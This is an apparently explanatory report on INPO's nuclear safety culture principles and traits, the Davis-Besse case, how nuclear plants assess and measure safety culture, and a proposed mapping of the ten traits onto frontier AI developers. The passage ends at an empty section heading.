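# INPO's principles and traits of nuclear safety culture as a template for assessing AI developers

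## What the 2004 principles and the 2012 traits say

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) published eight principles of nuclear safety culture in 2004 and replaced them with ten traits in 2012. Nuclear safety culture means, roughly, the values and behaviours by which a plant's leaders and staff put safety above output, schedule and cost. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build general-purpose AI models near the limit of current capability, also have to weigh safety against speed and revenue, so people who want to assess them look at these lists. Outside assessors cannot learn a company's priorities from its mission statement, but they can compare what its people do with the behaviour the lists describe.

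US nuclear operators founded INPO in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, to set standards and inspect one another. Membership is voluntary. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) is INPO's international counterpart and issued its own editions of the principles and the traits. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the government regulator, and its rules are binding.

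### Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Davis-Besse

The background chapter of INPO's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2004) begins with Three Mile Island, where INPO found faults in hardware, procedures, training, and attitudes toward safety and regulation. The 1986 Chernobyl accident involved many of the same weaknesses. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) coined the phrase "safety culture" that year in the review of that accident. The group defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the characteristics and attitudes that ensure safety issues get the attention they deserve "as an overriding priority".

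Events at Davis-Besse, a reactor in Oak Harbor, Ohio, run by the FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, directly prompted the principles. The reactor's cooling water contained boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but can corrode carbon steel. The lid of the reactor vessel, called the head, was carbon steel 6.63 inches thick, with nozzles passing through it for the control rods. By autumn 2001 the NRC knew that such nozzles were cracking at similar plants, and it asked the most susceptible plants to inspect theirs by 31 December. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its next refuelling shutdown in the spring. The NRC began preparing an order to close the plant, but after the company submitted further arguments, the agency let the reactor run until 16 February 2002.

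In March, as workers withdrew a repair machine from one of the nozzles, the nozzle tipped over because the steel that should have held it was gone. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* describes a cavity with a surface of 20 to 30 square inches that went through the head to a stainless steel liner about three-eighths of an inch thick. The liner had been holding back the full pressure of the reactor, though it was not designed to. If it had failed, the reactor would have lost coolant and depended on its emergency systems.

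No single bad decision explains the hole. The NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014) lists signs that the plant missed for years: boric acid had clogged the filters of radiation monitors, coated the fins of air coolers and piled up on the head, where a camera recorded it in 2000. The deposits seemed harmless because engineers expected leaking coolant to leave dry crystals, which do little damage. FirstEnergy cited a safety reason, the radiation dose to workers, when it asked to delay the inspection. The plant had also repeatedly deferred work that could have exposed the corrosion earlier.

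The NRC task force judged the event preventable and blamed the plant, the industry and the NRC, which had failed to put together information it already held. In 1993 the industry and the regulator had considered this kind of damage and thought it unlikely because someone would notice the leak first. The NRC later listed weaknesses in safety culture among the root causes. The plant stood idle for about two years. In 2006 FirstEnergy agreed to pay $28 million to defer prosecution, and admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false representations to the NRC to keep the reactor running. Courts convicted two of the three people indicted. "Failure of culture" therefore has a fairly definite meaning in this case. People at the plant had the evidence and had grown used to explaining it away, and some of them then misled the regulator about it.

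### The eight principles

INPO wrote the principles with an advisory group of seventeen. Thirteen were serving or retired executives and managers of power companies, two of them from Canada and Britain. One of the thirteen worked at FirstEnergy's Perry plant. The other four were a retired head of NRC operations, an officer of the Nuclear Energy Institute (the industry's trade association), an official of the federal board that oversees defence nuclear facilities, and the president of the Center for Life Cycle Sciences. The principles are therefore largely the work of people who ran reactors, which helps to explain their practical detail and their firmness about who gives the orders.

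The principles, with the gist of what stands under each, are as follows:

1. "Everyone is personally responsible for nuclear safety." A written line of responsibility runs from the board of directors to the individual worker.
2. "Leaders demonstrate commitment to safety." Managers spend time where the work happens and watch for production goals that send mixed signals.
3. "Trust permeates the organization." Staff can raise concerns without fear, and regulators receive complete and accurate information.
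4. "Decision-making reflects safety first." Operators have the authority to put the plant in a safe condition when something unexpected happens.
5. "Nuclear technology is recognized as special and unique." Staff take particular care over the chain reaction, the cooling of the core and the barriers that contain radioactive material.
6. "A questioning attitude is cultivated." People investigate anomalies and prepare for the worst case.
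7. "Organizational learning is embraced." The working assumption is that "it can happen here".
8. "Nuclear safety undergoes constant examination." Self-assessment and independent oversight work together, and nobody relies on a narrow set of indicators.

Beneath these stand 56 attributes, more specific statements of what each principle looks like in practice. They carry no numbers or codes.

### How the principles became traits

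The NRC used different terms from INPO. After Davis-Besse it revised its inspection programme to include safety culture, and its manual at the time listed thirteen "components", which inspectors divided further into "aspects". Plant managers therefore had to answer to INPO in one set of terms and to the NRC in another. INPO's *Traits of a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture* (2012) acknowledged that this had caused confusion within operating organisations about what the essential elements were.

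Producing a common text took about three years. At an NRC workshop in February 2010, reactor operators, hospitals, industrial users of radioactive material, INPO and members of the public agreed on a definition and eight traits. NRC staff thought the list neglected complacency. After an INPO study found strong support among plant personnel for a trait called "Questioning Attitude", the agency added it as the ninth, and all nine appeared in the NRC's *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011). The statement sets out an expectation and is not enforceable. The NRC also said that it would not monitor an organisation's values or track trends in them, and that the traits "were not developed to be used for inspection purposes".

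A panel from the NRC, INPO and the Nuclear Energy Institute developed the nine traits further through four more public workshops between December 2011 and January 2013. According to the NRC's *Safety Culture Common Language*, the panel sorted the competing terms under the nine headings, added decision-making as a tenth, divided the ten into 40 attributes and wrote examples for each. INPO published the traits and attributes in December 2012 as INPO 12-012. The NRC published the same language with the examples in March 2014, as NUREG-2165. The NRC's *Safety Culture Policy Statement* page, last reviewed in December 2025, still lists nine traits, so both counts are in use. Despite the 2011 disclaimer, the NRC has since added selected attributes from the common language to the manual its inspectors use to classify findings.

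INPO sorted the ten traits into three categories modelled on the IAEA's 1991 scheme. The last column of the table below gives the 2004 principles whose wording comes closest.

| Category | Trait (code) | Gist | Attributes | 2004 principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual commitment | Personal Accountability (PA) | Everyone takes responsibility for safety | 3 | 1 |
| Individual commitment | Questioning Attitude (QA) | People challenge conditions and assumptions | 4 | 5, 6 |
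| Individual commitment | Safety Communication (CO) | Information flows up as well as down | 4 | 2, 3 |
| Management commitment | Leadership Accountability (LA) | Leaders show commitment in decisions and behaviour | 8 | 1, 2, 8 |
| Management commitment | Decision-Making (DM) | Decisions are systematic and rigorous | 3 | 4 |
| Management commitment | Respectful Work Environment (WE) | Differing opinions get a fair hearing | 4 | 3 |
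| Management systems | Continuous Learning (CL) | The organisation learns from its own and others' experience | 4 | 7, 8 |
| Management systems | Problem Identification and Resolution (PI) | The organisation finds, ranks and fixes problems promptly | 4 | 6, 7 |
| Management systems | Environment for Raising Concerns (RC) | Staff can speak up without retaliation | 2 | 3 |
| Management systems | Work Processes (WP) | Planning and procedures keep work safe | 4 | 5 |

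### Four attributes in detail

Under QA.2, "Challenge the Unknown", whoever is doing the job has a duty to stop when conditions are uncertain, and work resumes only after someone has evaluated and managed the risk. The threshold for stopping is low in the NRC text's examples. A worker who finds a procedure unclear stops until someone has resolved the point, and a worker who sees an abnormal reading investigates it before blaming the instrument. The clogged filters at Davis-Besse were an abnormal sign of this kind.

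Under DM.2, "Conservative Bias", people choose the prudent option over one that is "simply allowable", and they proceed only when an action is shown to be safe, rather than stopping only when it is shown to be dangerous. The 2004 principles contained only the first part. INPO took the second, on the burden of proof, from the NRC's list of components in 2012. The rule is demanding, but Davis-Besse shows a limit to it. FirstEnergy submitted a case that the reactor was safe to run into 2002, and the NRC accepted it, but the case rested partly on false statements. An assessor who applies DM.2 therefore has to ask how good the evidence for safety was and whether anyone in a position to reject it had checked it.

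Under LA.3, leaders align incentives, sanctions and rewards with safety policy, so that they reinforce behaviour that treats safety as the overriding priority. The NRC examples are mostly about discipline and recognition. Managers reward people who raise safety issues, praise good conduct in public, and consider whether punishing one employee will frighten others into silence (the "chilling effect"). None of the examples mentions executive pay, but INPO addressed it briefly in 2004, writing that incentive programmes for senior management should "reflect a bias toward long-term plant performance and safety". The 2004 document is therefore a better basis for examining bonuses or share awards.

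The fourth attribute, RC.2, provides for a way to raise and resolve concerns "that is independent of line management influence". Line management is the chain of command that runs operations, as opposed to reviewers, auditors and advisers. Staff can use the channel in confidence, and the organisation resolves their concerns in good time. In the 2004 principles, INPO wrote only that personnel can raise concerns without fear and trust that someone will address them. The older NRC component said that if a plant had a separate channel, it should not report to the managers who would normally deal with the issue. The 2012 attribute drops the "if" and describes a healthy organisation as having such a channel. The NRC examples add that those who answer concerns need to be competent to do so and that the person who raised a concern hears back.

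### What the revision weakened and what it kept

The definition of safety culture changed most visibly. In 2004 INPO defined it as an organisation's values and behaviours, modelled by leaders and internalised by members, "that serve to make nuclear safety the overriding priority". The 2012 definition, taken from the NRC's workshop, refers to core values and behaviours that result from "a collective commitment by leaders and individuals to emphasize safety over competing goals", in order to protect people and the environment. This wording is softer, because an overriding priority comes first whenever goals conflict, whereas an organisation can emphasise safety strongly and still sometimes put the schedule first. INPO explained that the definition had to serve every industry that uses nuclear technology, and added that for commercial power plants safety "remains the overriding priority". The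 phrase still appears in five of the 40 attributes, including LA.3. Anyone who borrows the 2012 definition without those attributes therefore adopts a weaker standard than the one INPO set for reactors.

The principle on "special and unique" technology was cut back more. In 2004 it was a full principle with seven attributes on matters such as core reactivity, cooling and design margins. By 2012 it had become QA.1, which keeps the old title but has only one sentence of text, roughly that complex technologies can fail in unpredictable ways, which would also be true of a refinery or an aircraft. The concrete safeguards moved elsewhere, mainly to WP.2 on design margins, and the reactor-specific detail under QA.1 is now in the NRC's examples.

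In 2004 INPO held that the line organisation, from the chief executive down, is "the only source of direction". Oversight committees, review boards and outside advisers supply information that management needs, but they "are not allowed to dilute or undermine line authority and accountability". The 2012 attributes do not state this rule. LA.6 merely has leaders define roles, responsibilities and authorities clearly, and DM.3 keeps a single point of accountability for each safety decision. The rule reappears as an illustration in the fourth NRC example under LA.6, where recommendations from review boards and independent oversight bodies "do not override senior managers' ultimate responsibility for decisions affecting nuclear safety". The emphasis has moved from restraining reviewers to holding managers responsible, but the substance is much the same. It is also compatible with RC.2, because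 people can raise a concern outside the chain of command while the decision, and responsibility for it, remain with line management.

WANO issued its own editions shortly after INPO's, the principles in 2006 and the traits in May 2013 (PL 2013-1). WANO's *Traits of a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture* has the same ten traits and 40 attributes as INPO's, with small differences that an assessor should know about before quoting one edition for the other. In WANO's DM.2, the burden-of-proof sentence opens with "For example", which makes it an illustration of prudence rather than a rule, as it is in INPO's. In WANO's RC.2, staff raise issues "with an expectation" of a timely resolution, whereas in INPO's the organisation resolves them.

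### How INPO meant the lists to be used

The stated goal of both INPO documents is "creating a framework for open discussion" about safety culture. Neither prescribes a programme or a method. INPO encourages utility managers to set the text closely against how their own plants run from day to day, and to work on whatever gaps they find. INPO's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture Addendum I* (2009) describes behaviours for each level of staff, from executives to individual workers, and warns that it "is not intended to be used as a checklist".

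INPO's documents set no pass mark either, so a company that says it "meets" the traits has no threshold to cite. INPO places the health of a plant's culture "anywhere along a broad continuum" and thinks it possible to tell which end a plant tends toward. It advises leaders to measure often and to watch trends rather than absolute values. The industry developed a measurement procedure separately. IAEA advisers had already predicted in 1991 that everyone who reads a description of good safety culture would answer "But this is what we do already", so they listed the tangible signs that such a culture should produce.

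## How a nuclear plant assesses itself, and what the results predict

US plants look for such signs in two ways. Several times a year, managers go through the plant's own records, and every two years a team surveys and interviews the staff. INPO called for the assessment every two years in its report on Davis-Besse but left the method open. By 2009 some plants relied on a survey alone while others added interviews, and they did not all measure themselves against the same list. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) therefore drafted a common procedure, NEI 09-07. The 2009 draft, *Fostering a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*, used INPO's principles, and the 2014 revision, *Fostering a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture*, uses the traits.

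### The regular review of plant records

The largest source of data is the corrective action program, the system in which a plant records, ranks and fixes its problems. It holds too much to read in full, so each plant selects part of it to review, such as cause investigations, trends and anonymous reports. In the 2014 revision, NEI asks for special attention to entries whose writers sound angry or frustrated, or doubt that managers can fix a long-standing problem. A report of a leaking valve would matter more to the reviewers if its writer complained of having reported it three times before.

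NEI also considers NRC correspondence, earlier culture assessments, and evaluations by INPO and insurers to be rich sources. It expects less from audits and from performance trends such as deferred maintenance, and lets each plant choose which sources to use.

Staff concerns need separate handling because they are confidential. The reviewers may see only the trends, and some information goes directly to senior managers. Most concerns come through the employee concerns program, which lets people raise an issue outside the chain of command, as attribute RC.2 requires. Others are grievances, harassment claims or allegations that staff have taken straight to the NRC.

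A monitoring panel of middle managers and the people who run each source of data then meets three or four times a year to review the material. The sample procedure in the 2009 draft called for the site vice president to choose at least five experienced nuclear professionals, with four as a quorum. Support staff usually sort the items by trait before the meeting. The panel discusses what the patterns mean and sends a written report, with recommended actions, to the site leadership team.

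That team consists of the site vice president, the plant manager and the managers who report to them. It meets at least twice a year, or at least three times if the plant merges the team with the panel. Its members add their own observations, judge the health of each trait, and record strengths, acceptable areas and opportunities for improvement. The chair notes dissenting opinions. Every action has an owner and a due date, and the plant tracks it to completion, often in the corrective action program. Actions include new training, policy changes and new assessments by outsiders. The leaders tell the staff what they concluded, and the panel later checks whether the actions worked.

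This arrangement fits INPO's view that line management must own safety, but its weakness is that the leadership team judges its own conduct when it assesses the Leadership Accountability trait. The main checks are NRC inspectors and an off-site safety review board, often made up of former regulators and industry leaders. NEI expects the board to step in if the leaders stop criticising themselves.

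### The two-yearly assessment

The 2009 draft describes three versions of the periodic assessment, which differ mostly in how many outsiders take part.

| | Self-assessment | Independent | Third-party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasion | INPO's two-yearly requirement | Site vice president wants a deeper look | Plant reaches the fourth of the NRC's five levels of oversight |
| Usual length | One week | One week | Two weeks |
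| Assessors | Four from the site, four from elsewhere | Eight to ten from outside the site, at least half from outside the company | Ten, all from outside the company |
| Interviews | 40 to 60 | About a fifth more | About twice as many |
| Behavioural scientist | No | Optional | Required |

In every version, the team leader and a senior executive on the team come from outside the site. All employees receive the survey, and the goal is a 70 per cent response rate. A self-assessment also includes about 15 observations of people at work.

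The survey comes first because it reaches everyone and shows which departments or levels of staff give low scores, but not why. Interviewers therefore use the results to decide where to probe, following the Industry Joint Initiative's *Nuclear Safety Culture Assessment Process Manual* (2009). They work in pairs, avoid yes-or-no questions, and keep asking until they have a concrete example. No one sits in a group interview with their own boss. Afterwards the pair must agree on one score for each question and explain any shortfall with an example or a quotation. The scores go into a database during the week, so the team can arrange more interviews where a weakness appears.

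NRC guidance attached to the manual says that group interviews take less time, but advises against them for sensitive subjects or where colleagues are in conflict, because participants may feel pressure to agree. Individual interviews suit those subjects better, though interviewers need to speak to about 10 per cent of the workforce to get an adequate picture. The NRC also rules out relying on a single interviewee's account until another source has confirmed it.

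Each pair of interviewers usually has one person from the plant and one from outside. The insider knows the work well enough to tell a real hazard from a routine complaint, while the outsider is more likely to see habits that the staff no longer notice. But an employee who fears retaliation may not speak freely in front of someone from the same plant, so the independent version, which has no assessors from the site, is safer for questions about raising concerns.

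The last choice is whether to judge by an absolute score or a trend. Like INPO, NEI favours the trend, and advises panels to plot results over a rolling 18 months and look at the slope. A trend in survey scores is meaningful only if the people who answer are comparable from one round to the next.

### An invented example: the average that did not move

Suppose a maintenance department of 80 people answers the same survey twice, two years apart, on a scale from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). All the figures are invented.

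| | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 64 (80%) | 44 (55%) |
| Questioning Attitude | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Respectful Work Environment | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Problem Identification and Resolution | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Environment for Raising Concerns | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Average of the four | 3.7 | 3.7 |

The department's score can stay the same while confidence falls, if the unhappiest people stop replying. Suppose the 20 people who dropped out after round one had given Environment for Raising Concerns an average of 3.1, and the other 44 had given it 4.0, for an overall average of 3.7. In round two only the 44 reply, and their average has fallen to 3.7, so the department's score is unchanged. If the other 20 had replied and had also slipped by 0.3, to 2.8, the average for all 64 would have been 3.4.

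An anonymous survey doesn't show the assessor why the response rate fell. The reason may be innocent, such as a refuelling shutdown that left no time for forms. The assessor next breaks the response rate down by crew and by level. If the fall is concentrated under one supervisor, a shutdown probably doesn't explain it. The assessor then looks at anonymous entries in the corrective action program, use of the employee concerns program and allegations to the NRC. These also need careful interpretation, since a drop in reports can mean either fewer problems or less trust.

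Interviews come next, with names drawn at random from the staff list because volunteers would reproduce the survey's bias. The NRC guidance suggests interviewing about 20 per cent of a work group closely tied to a performance problem, which here would be 16 people. Interviewers could usefully ask whether anything changed after round one. Until the interviews are done, the assessment should list this trait as "unknown".

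### What went wrong in the 2010 pilots

Several plants tried the NEI procedure before it was formally issued, and NRC staff watched their meetings. NEI had a large stake in the result because its 2009 draft proposed that the NRC stop issuing "substantive cross-cutting issues". The NRC gives a plant these formal notices when inspectors repeatedly trace their findings to the same underlying weakness and the plant doesn't respond adequately. NEI argued that the industry's own process would give a broader picture.

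The NRC's *NEI 09-07 Fostering a Strong Safety Culture* (2010), a presentation to the industry that July, reported that the pilot plants differed in how closely they followed the guidance, what information they brought to the panel and how serious an item had to be before anyone discussed it. The NRC's handouts for the same meeting (2010) recorded that participants were "struggling with thresholds for coding the data". One leadership team did not use the quantitative worksheet because it found the data hard to interpret. One report did not cover what had happened to earlier recommendations.

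Any count of evidence by trait depends on how the panel codes it. If one plant's panel files every skipped procedure step under Work Processes and another's files only those that caused an event, the first plant will seem to have the worse culture. The counts can also shift within a plant when the panel's membership changes. Still, at one pilot plant the process identified procedure use as an area for improvement, and the NRC had issued a notice on the same subject. The NRC staff also thought it useful to have such a varied panel review safety culture regularly, though some plants gained much more from it than others.

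In the early years of use, some plants concentrated on reviewing and trending data, and the process was easily overloaded. NEI's 2014 revision therefore calls for fewer, richer sources and more self-critical discussion, and offers five ways to organise the meetings. These changes make the review more useful to a plant's managers but make it harder to compare plants.

### A survey as the start of an inquiry

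A 1996 survey of a plant's engineering department shows what discussion can add. Carroll, a researcher at the MIT Sloan School of Management, worked on the survey as a consultant and describes it in *Safety Culture as an Ongoing Process*. The vice president in charge had noticed that some engineers would not speak up at department meetings. The NRC had recently closed all three reactors at another plant, Millstone, partly over allegations that managers had harassed people who raised concerns.

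Of 130 employees, 115 replied. Ninety-nine per cent agreed that safety and quality were as much their responsibility as anyone's, but 85 per cent also agreed that too many people at the plant worried about being blamed for mistakes. Answers differed sharply within the department. Ninety-one per cent of supervisors and managers thought that colleagues fixed problems with procedures in good time, compared with 48 per cent of other staff. Sixty-five per cent of the design group said senior management made workers uncomfortable about raising concerns, compared with 11 per cent of the fuels group.

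Carroll's team did not draw conclusions from these numbers alone, because the 85 per cent could mean that managers blamed people, that engineers worried too much or that there were too many mistakes. The team discussed the results in group interviews of four to ten people, kept supervisors apart from their staff and wrote its notes on a flip chart that everyone could see. The engineers explained that management remembered rare mistakes and that, after recent job cuts, they feared losing their jobs over a mistake on their record. They also said that the plant more readily rewarded people who handled crises than people who prevented them.

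The team judged the department's safety culture "essentially healthy". But half the respondents had said that senior management made people uncomfortable about raising concerns, and with no agreed standard, another team could have judged the same figures more harshly. At least two of three senior managers who received private feedback tried to change their behaviour, and the plant started an employee concerns program in 1997. But Carroll knew of no specific actions by the departments, and the plant treated the exercise as a one-time "snapshot", so it could not tell whether the engineers' fear of blame had eased.

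### Do the scores track safety?

*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) is the most direct test in US plants. In the summer of 2010 INPO surveyed staff at 63 nuclear sites, 97 per cent of those operating in the country, and the study used 2,876 responses. The survey started with 110 statements, some of them drawn from INPO's 2004 principles. The researchers cut these to 60 and sorted them into nine groups using factor analysis, which finds statements that people tend to answer alike. The groups were management commitment, willingness to raise concerns, decision-making, supervisors' responsibility, questioning attitude, safety communication, personal responsibility, priority of safety, and training quality.

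They then compared each site's average score with eleven measures of its performance in 2010 and 2011. Correlations range from −1 to 1, and a negative correlation here means that sites with higher scores tended to have fewer problems. A dagger marks results statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Measure | Same year (2010) | Next year (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37† | −0.27† |
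| Allegations to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36† |
| NRC findings linked to an underlying weakness | −0.39† | −0.20 |
| Those concerning human performance | −0.28† | −0.12 |
| Those concerning finding and fixing problems | −0.37† | −0.27† |
| Substantive cross-cutting issues | −0.23 | −0.26† |
| Level of NRC oversight | −0.23 | −0.30† |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27† | −0.45† |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36† | −0.22 |
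| Output lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31† |
| Industrial accidents | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Thirteen of the 22 correlations are significant, where chance alone would produce about one, so the survey scores are related to at least some of the measures. The relationships are modest. Squaring the significant correlations shows that the survey score statistically accounts for roughly 7 to 20 per cent of the differences between sites. Only three measures correlated significantly with the survey score in both years, and the rate of industrial accidents did so in neither. A good record on injuries is therefore weak evidence of a good nuclear safety culture.

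Low scores on the questions about questioning attitude correlated with more allegations to the NRC in both years (−0.41 and −0.48). The questions about personal responsibility were nearly useless, because almost everyone agreed strongly with statements such as "it is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns". Carroll's engineers had also agreed strongly with such statements. An assessor learns more by asking people what their managers and colleagues do.

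Only 48 per cent of the people invited to the survey responded, well short of the 70 per cent goal that NEI's 2009 draft set for a single plant's assessment, and each site's score was based on an average of 46 people. Several of the measures are also judgements by NRC inspectors, who may have formed the same impression of a plant as its staff. The results for shutdowns and chemistry are more persuasive because they depend less on opinion. Morrow and Barnes worked for the NRC, and Koves, who helped to revise NEI 09-07, worked for INPO, which owned the survey data. Those ties gave the researchers access that outsiders would have struggled to get, but both organisations had an interest in showing that safety culture matters.

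### Why a higher score may not make a plant safer

Even a strong correlation between culture scores and plant performance would not show which came first. Several shutdowns and a critical inspection may demoralise a plant's staff, who then give low scores. In *An Empirical Analysis of Human Performance and Nuclear Safety Culture*, an earlier analysis for the NRC, Joe and Blackwood (2006) studied the safety-conscious work environment, in which staff can raise concerns without fear of retaliation. They expected it and human performance to influence each other, so they ran two sets of regressions. One used data on human performance to predict the state of the work environment, and the other used allegations to predict human performance. This tests for a connection in each direction, but it cannot by itself separate cause from effect.

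A third factor may also drive both. An owner with money can replace worn equipment, hire enough people and train them well, which would improve the survey scores and reduce shutdowns even if attitudes had no effect on safety. The next-year results in the 2014 study do not settle whether attitudes affect safety, because a plant that performs badly in one year may well do so in the next. To show that the survey predicts problems that a plant's existing record does not, researchers would have to control for that record. Morrow and colleagues call their findings exploratory and say that repeated surveys over several years would be needed.

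Managers can also raise the score without changing anything else, for instance by coaching staff on the right answers or making critics reluctant to reply. The correlations come from a survey whose results INPO used for research, and they might weaken if bonuses or regulatory relief depended on the score. Better evidence would come from plants that made a specific change at different dates, such as protecting supervisors' time in the field. Researchers could then see whether scores, and later safety metrics, improved after each change.

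### The British inventory and the doubts about older surveys

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) commissioned a new questionnaire in 2022 because it thought the existing ones had limitations. *Development of a safety culture model and measure* (Shaw, 2023) argues that some nuclear surveys lack strong validity, meaning they may not measure what they are meant to or predict safety outcomes well. It cites a test of an IAEA model of safety culture and a review of "maturity models", which sort organisations by stage of development. The criticism is reasonable, but it does not show that every older survey fails. Neither source directly tests INPO's survey, and Shaw, an ONR inspector, led the project to replace the older tools.

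Siegl, Clarke and colleagues built the replacement at the University of Manchester and describe the process in *Development of a Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory*. They asked 14 workers to think aloud as they answered draft questions. The workers kept saying that their answers about "leaders" depended on which leaders the question meant, so the researchers split leadership into two dimensions. The final version has 60 questions on six dimensions: senior leadership, line management, immersion (whether people feel valued and engaged), accountability, challenge and reporting. Shorter versions have 30 and 15 questions.

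Asking about line managers and senior leaders separately revealed a gap that a single question about "management" would have hidden. In an April 2023 survey of 3,480 workers at 15 of Britain's 17 licensed nuclear organisations, line managers scored 4.28 out of 5 for acting consistently with their safety messages, while senior leaders scored 3.59.

To test the scores against safety, the researchers asked 67 ONR inspectors to rate the organisations they inspected. Organisations with high ratings scored better on all six dimensions than those with low ratings, but the difference between high and medium performers was significant only for senior leadership, accountability and reporting. The researchers left out accident and incident data because accidents are rare and organisations record incidents differently, so a site that reports honestly can look worse than one that under-reports. This was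 sensible, but it means the evidence rests on opinion. The inventory also accounted for 48 per cent of the variation in workers' ratings of their organisation's safety performance, but this result is less impressive than it sounds because the same people supplied both sets of answers.

ONR launched the inventory in June 2025. A year later, over half of Britain's licensed nuclear sites and several suppliers had adopted it, according to ONR's *Improving nuclear safety culture with the Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory* (2026). ONR sets no target score and does not treat the results as a regulatory judgement, which reduces the incentive to coach staff on their answers. A government-backed review of nuclear regulation has added some pressure by calling on boards to assess and manage safety culture, and names the inventory as a way to do so. Other industries may use the questions for non-commercial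 purposes, but Shaw warns that an adapted version may be inaccurate unless researchers test it in its new setting.

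## Applying the traits to a frontier AI developer

Proposals for AI companies to learn from nuclear safety rarely mention INPO's principles or traits. Two works that link AI with nuclear power mention the traits, but neither applies them to an AI developer. *When Move Fast Meets Nuclear Safety Culture in the Age of AI*, a blog post by the reactor vendor NuScale Power, contrasts them with the speed of the technology firms that now want new reactors. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) cites them in a discussion of AI used inside the nuclear industry. Some of the proposals for AI companies borrow INPO's institutional design, in which companies inspect one another. Most of the rest draw on nuclear safety culture in general, often as the IAEA defines it.

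### What AI proposals take from nuclear power

In *Affirmative safety* (2024), Wasil, Clymer and colleagues argued that developers of high-risk AI should have to show a regulator that their activities keep certain risks below set thresholds. Their illustrative threshold for AI-enabled biological weapons was 1 in 100,000. This applies DM.2's burden of proof to a whole company. Most of the evidence they discuss is technical, but they also want evidence of information security, emergency response and safety culture. Their model for assessing culture is the IAEA's review teams, which watch people work, read documents, interview and survey staff, and examine the plant's past decisions. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) also suggests that auditors could assess developers' safety culture, and points to the IAEA's site visits.

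Wasil and colleagues would let a developer either present evidence of its culture or earn "sufficiently high scores" from independent assessors. The second option is weaker. Managers would have a strong reason to coach their staff if permission to launch a model depended on a survey score, and coaching can change survey answers more easily than it can change a record of past decisions.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works and sorted them into four areas: the early history of the technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Safety culture comes up in the last area, which Hatz calls relatively new, but the discussion does not mention INPO. Critics of the analogy object that AI is software, that it changes quickly, and that people disagree about its dangers. Hatz answers that the comparison is useful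 even where a nuclear practice fails to transfer, because the reason it fails is worth knowing. That is a fair defence of studying INPO's ten traits, but it does not justify adopting them all without examining each one.

The best-known recent appeal to nuclear practice came in October 2026 from David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team. Newtalk's *OpenAI前工程師：AI業應效法核電廠採多重安全防護* (2026) reports that Robinson had overseen the safety reports for 12 product launches and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks. After quitting, Robinson wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company "has thrived by trial and error" and that this approach no longer works. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes the proposed remedy as layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake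 cannot lead to disaster. This has more to do with defence in depth, which INPO covers under WP.2, than with attitudes. But Robinson also made a claim about culture by tracing recent errors to how quickly and flexibly people worked.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models. It also said it was keeping its models from becoming more capable than it could safely manage. The first three measures would add layers of the kind Robinson wants, but they do not address the complaint that the company "sprints from one launch to the next". Robinson saw many launches closely, so the account is worth taking seriously, but an assessor would need to interview people who stayed at the company to find out how many of them agree.

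Constantin reports that in the same week OpenAI shelved the launch of its Astra model after the model failed the company's own safety tests. DM.2 calls for decisions like this one. An assessor would still ask whether OpenAI had set the pass mark before the test, and what it did the last time a model failed.

### The ten traits at an AI developer

INPO wrote the traits for nuclear plants and has not adapted them for AI developers. The AI columns below are a new proposal, and nobody has tested them at a developer.

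| Trait | At a nuclear plant | At an AI developer | Evidence to request | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Accountability | Staff know which standards they answer for | Each model has a named person who answers for its risks | Sign-off records, job descriptions | Roles named in published safety frameworks |
| Questioning Attitude | Workers stop when conditions are uncertain | Researchers halt a run, test or launch when a result makes no sense | Log of halted work, with who restarted it and why | A few delayed launches |
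| Safety Communication | Staff speak candidly to managers, auditors and regulators | Bad test results reach the board and outside testers intact | Raw results set beside the reports drawn from them | Safety reports published at launch |
| Leadership Accountability | Leaders fund safety and reward it | Safety teams get enough people, computing power and time | Computing budgets, bonus criteria, launch targets | Executives' statements |
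| Decision-Making | Operators put the plant in a safe condition when in doubt | A launch waits for evidence that the model is safe enough | Minutes of launch decisions, including overruled advice | Launch rules in frameworks |
| Respectful Work Environment | Managers resolve professional disagreements fairly | A researcher can oppose a launch without losing standing | Written dissents and what came of them | Public resignations |
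| Continuous Learning | Plants study events at other plants | Developers check their own systems after a rival's incident | Reviews of rivals' incidents and the changes that followed | Published incident reports |
| Problem Identification and Resolution | Staff log small faults and the plant fixes their causes | One log covers near misses, security gaps and odd model behaviour | A sample of entries, followed from report to fix | Incidents the company discloses |
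| Environment for Raising Concerns | Staff have a channel outside line management | Staff can bypass research and product managers | Case files, reply times, later careers of those who complained | Whistleblower policies |
| Work Processes | Staff follow procedures and guard design margins | Staff check test environments and model access against written rules | Configuration checks, list of exceptions | Security sections of frameworks |

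The last column lists mostly company documents and staff departures. Outsiders learn what a company has promised and occasionally why someone left, but they see little of the ordinary work to which INPO's attributes apply.

### Which traits carry over

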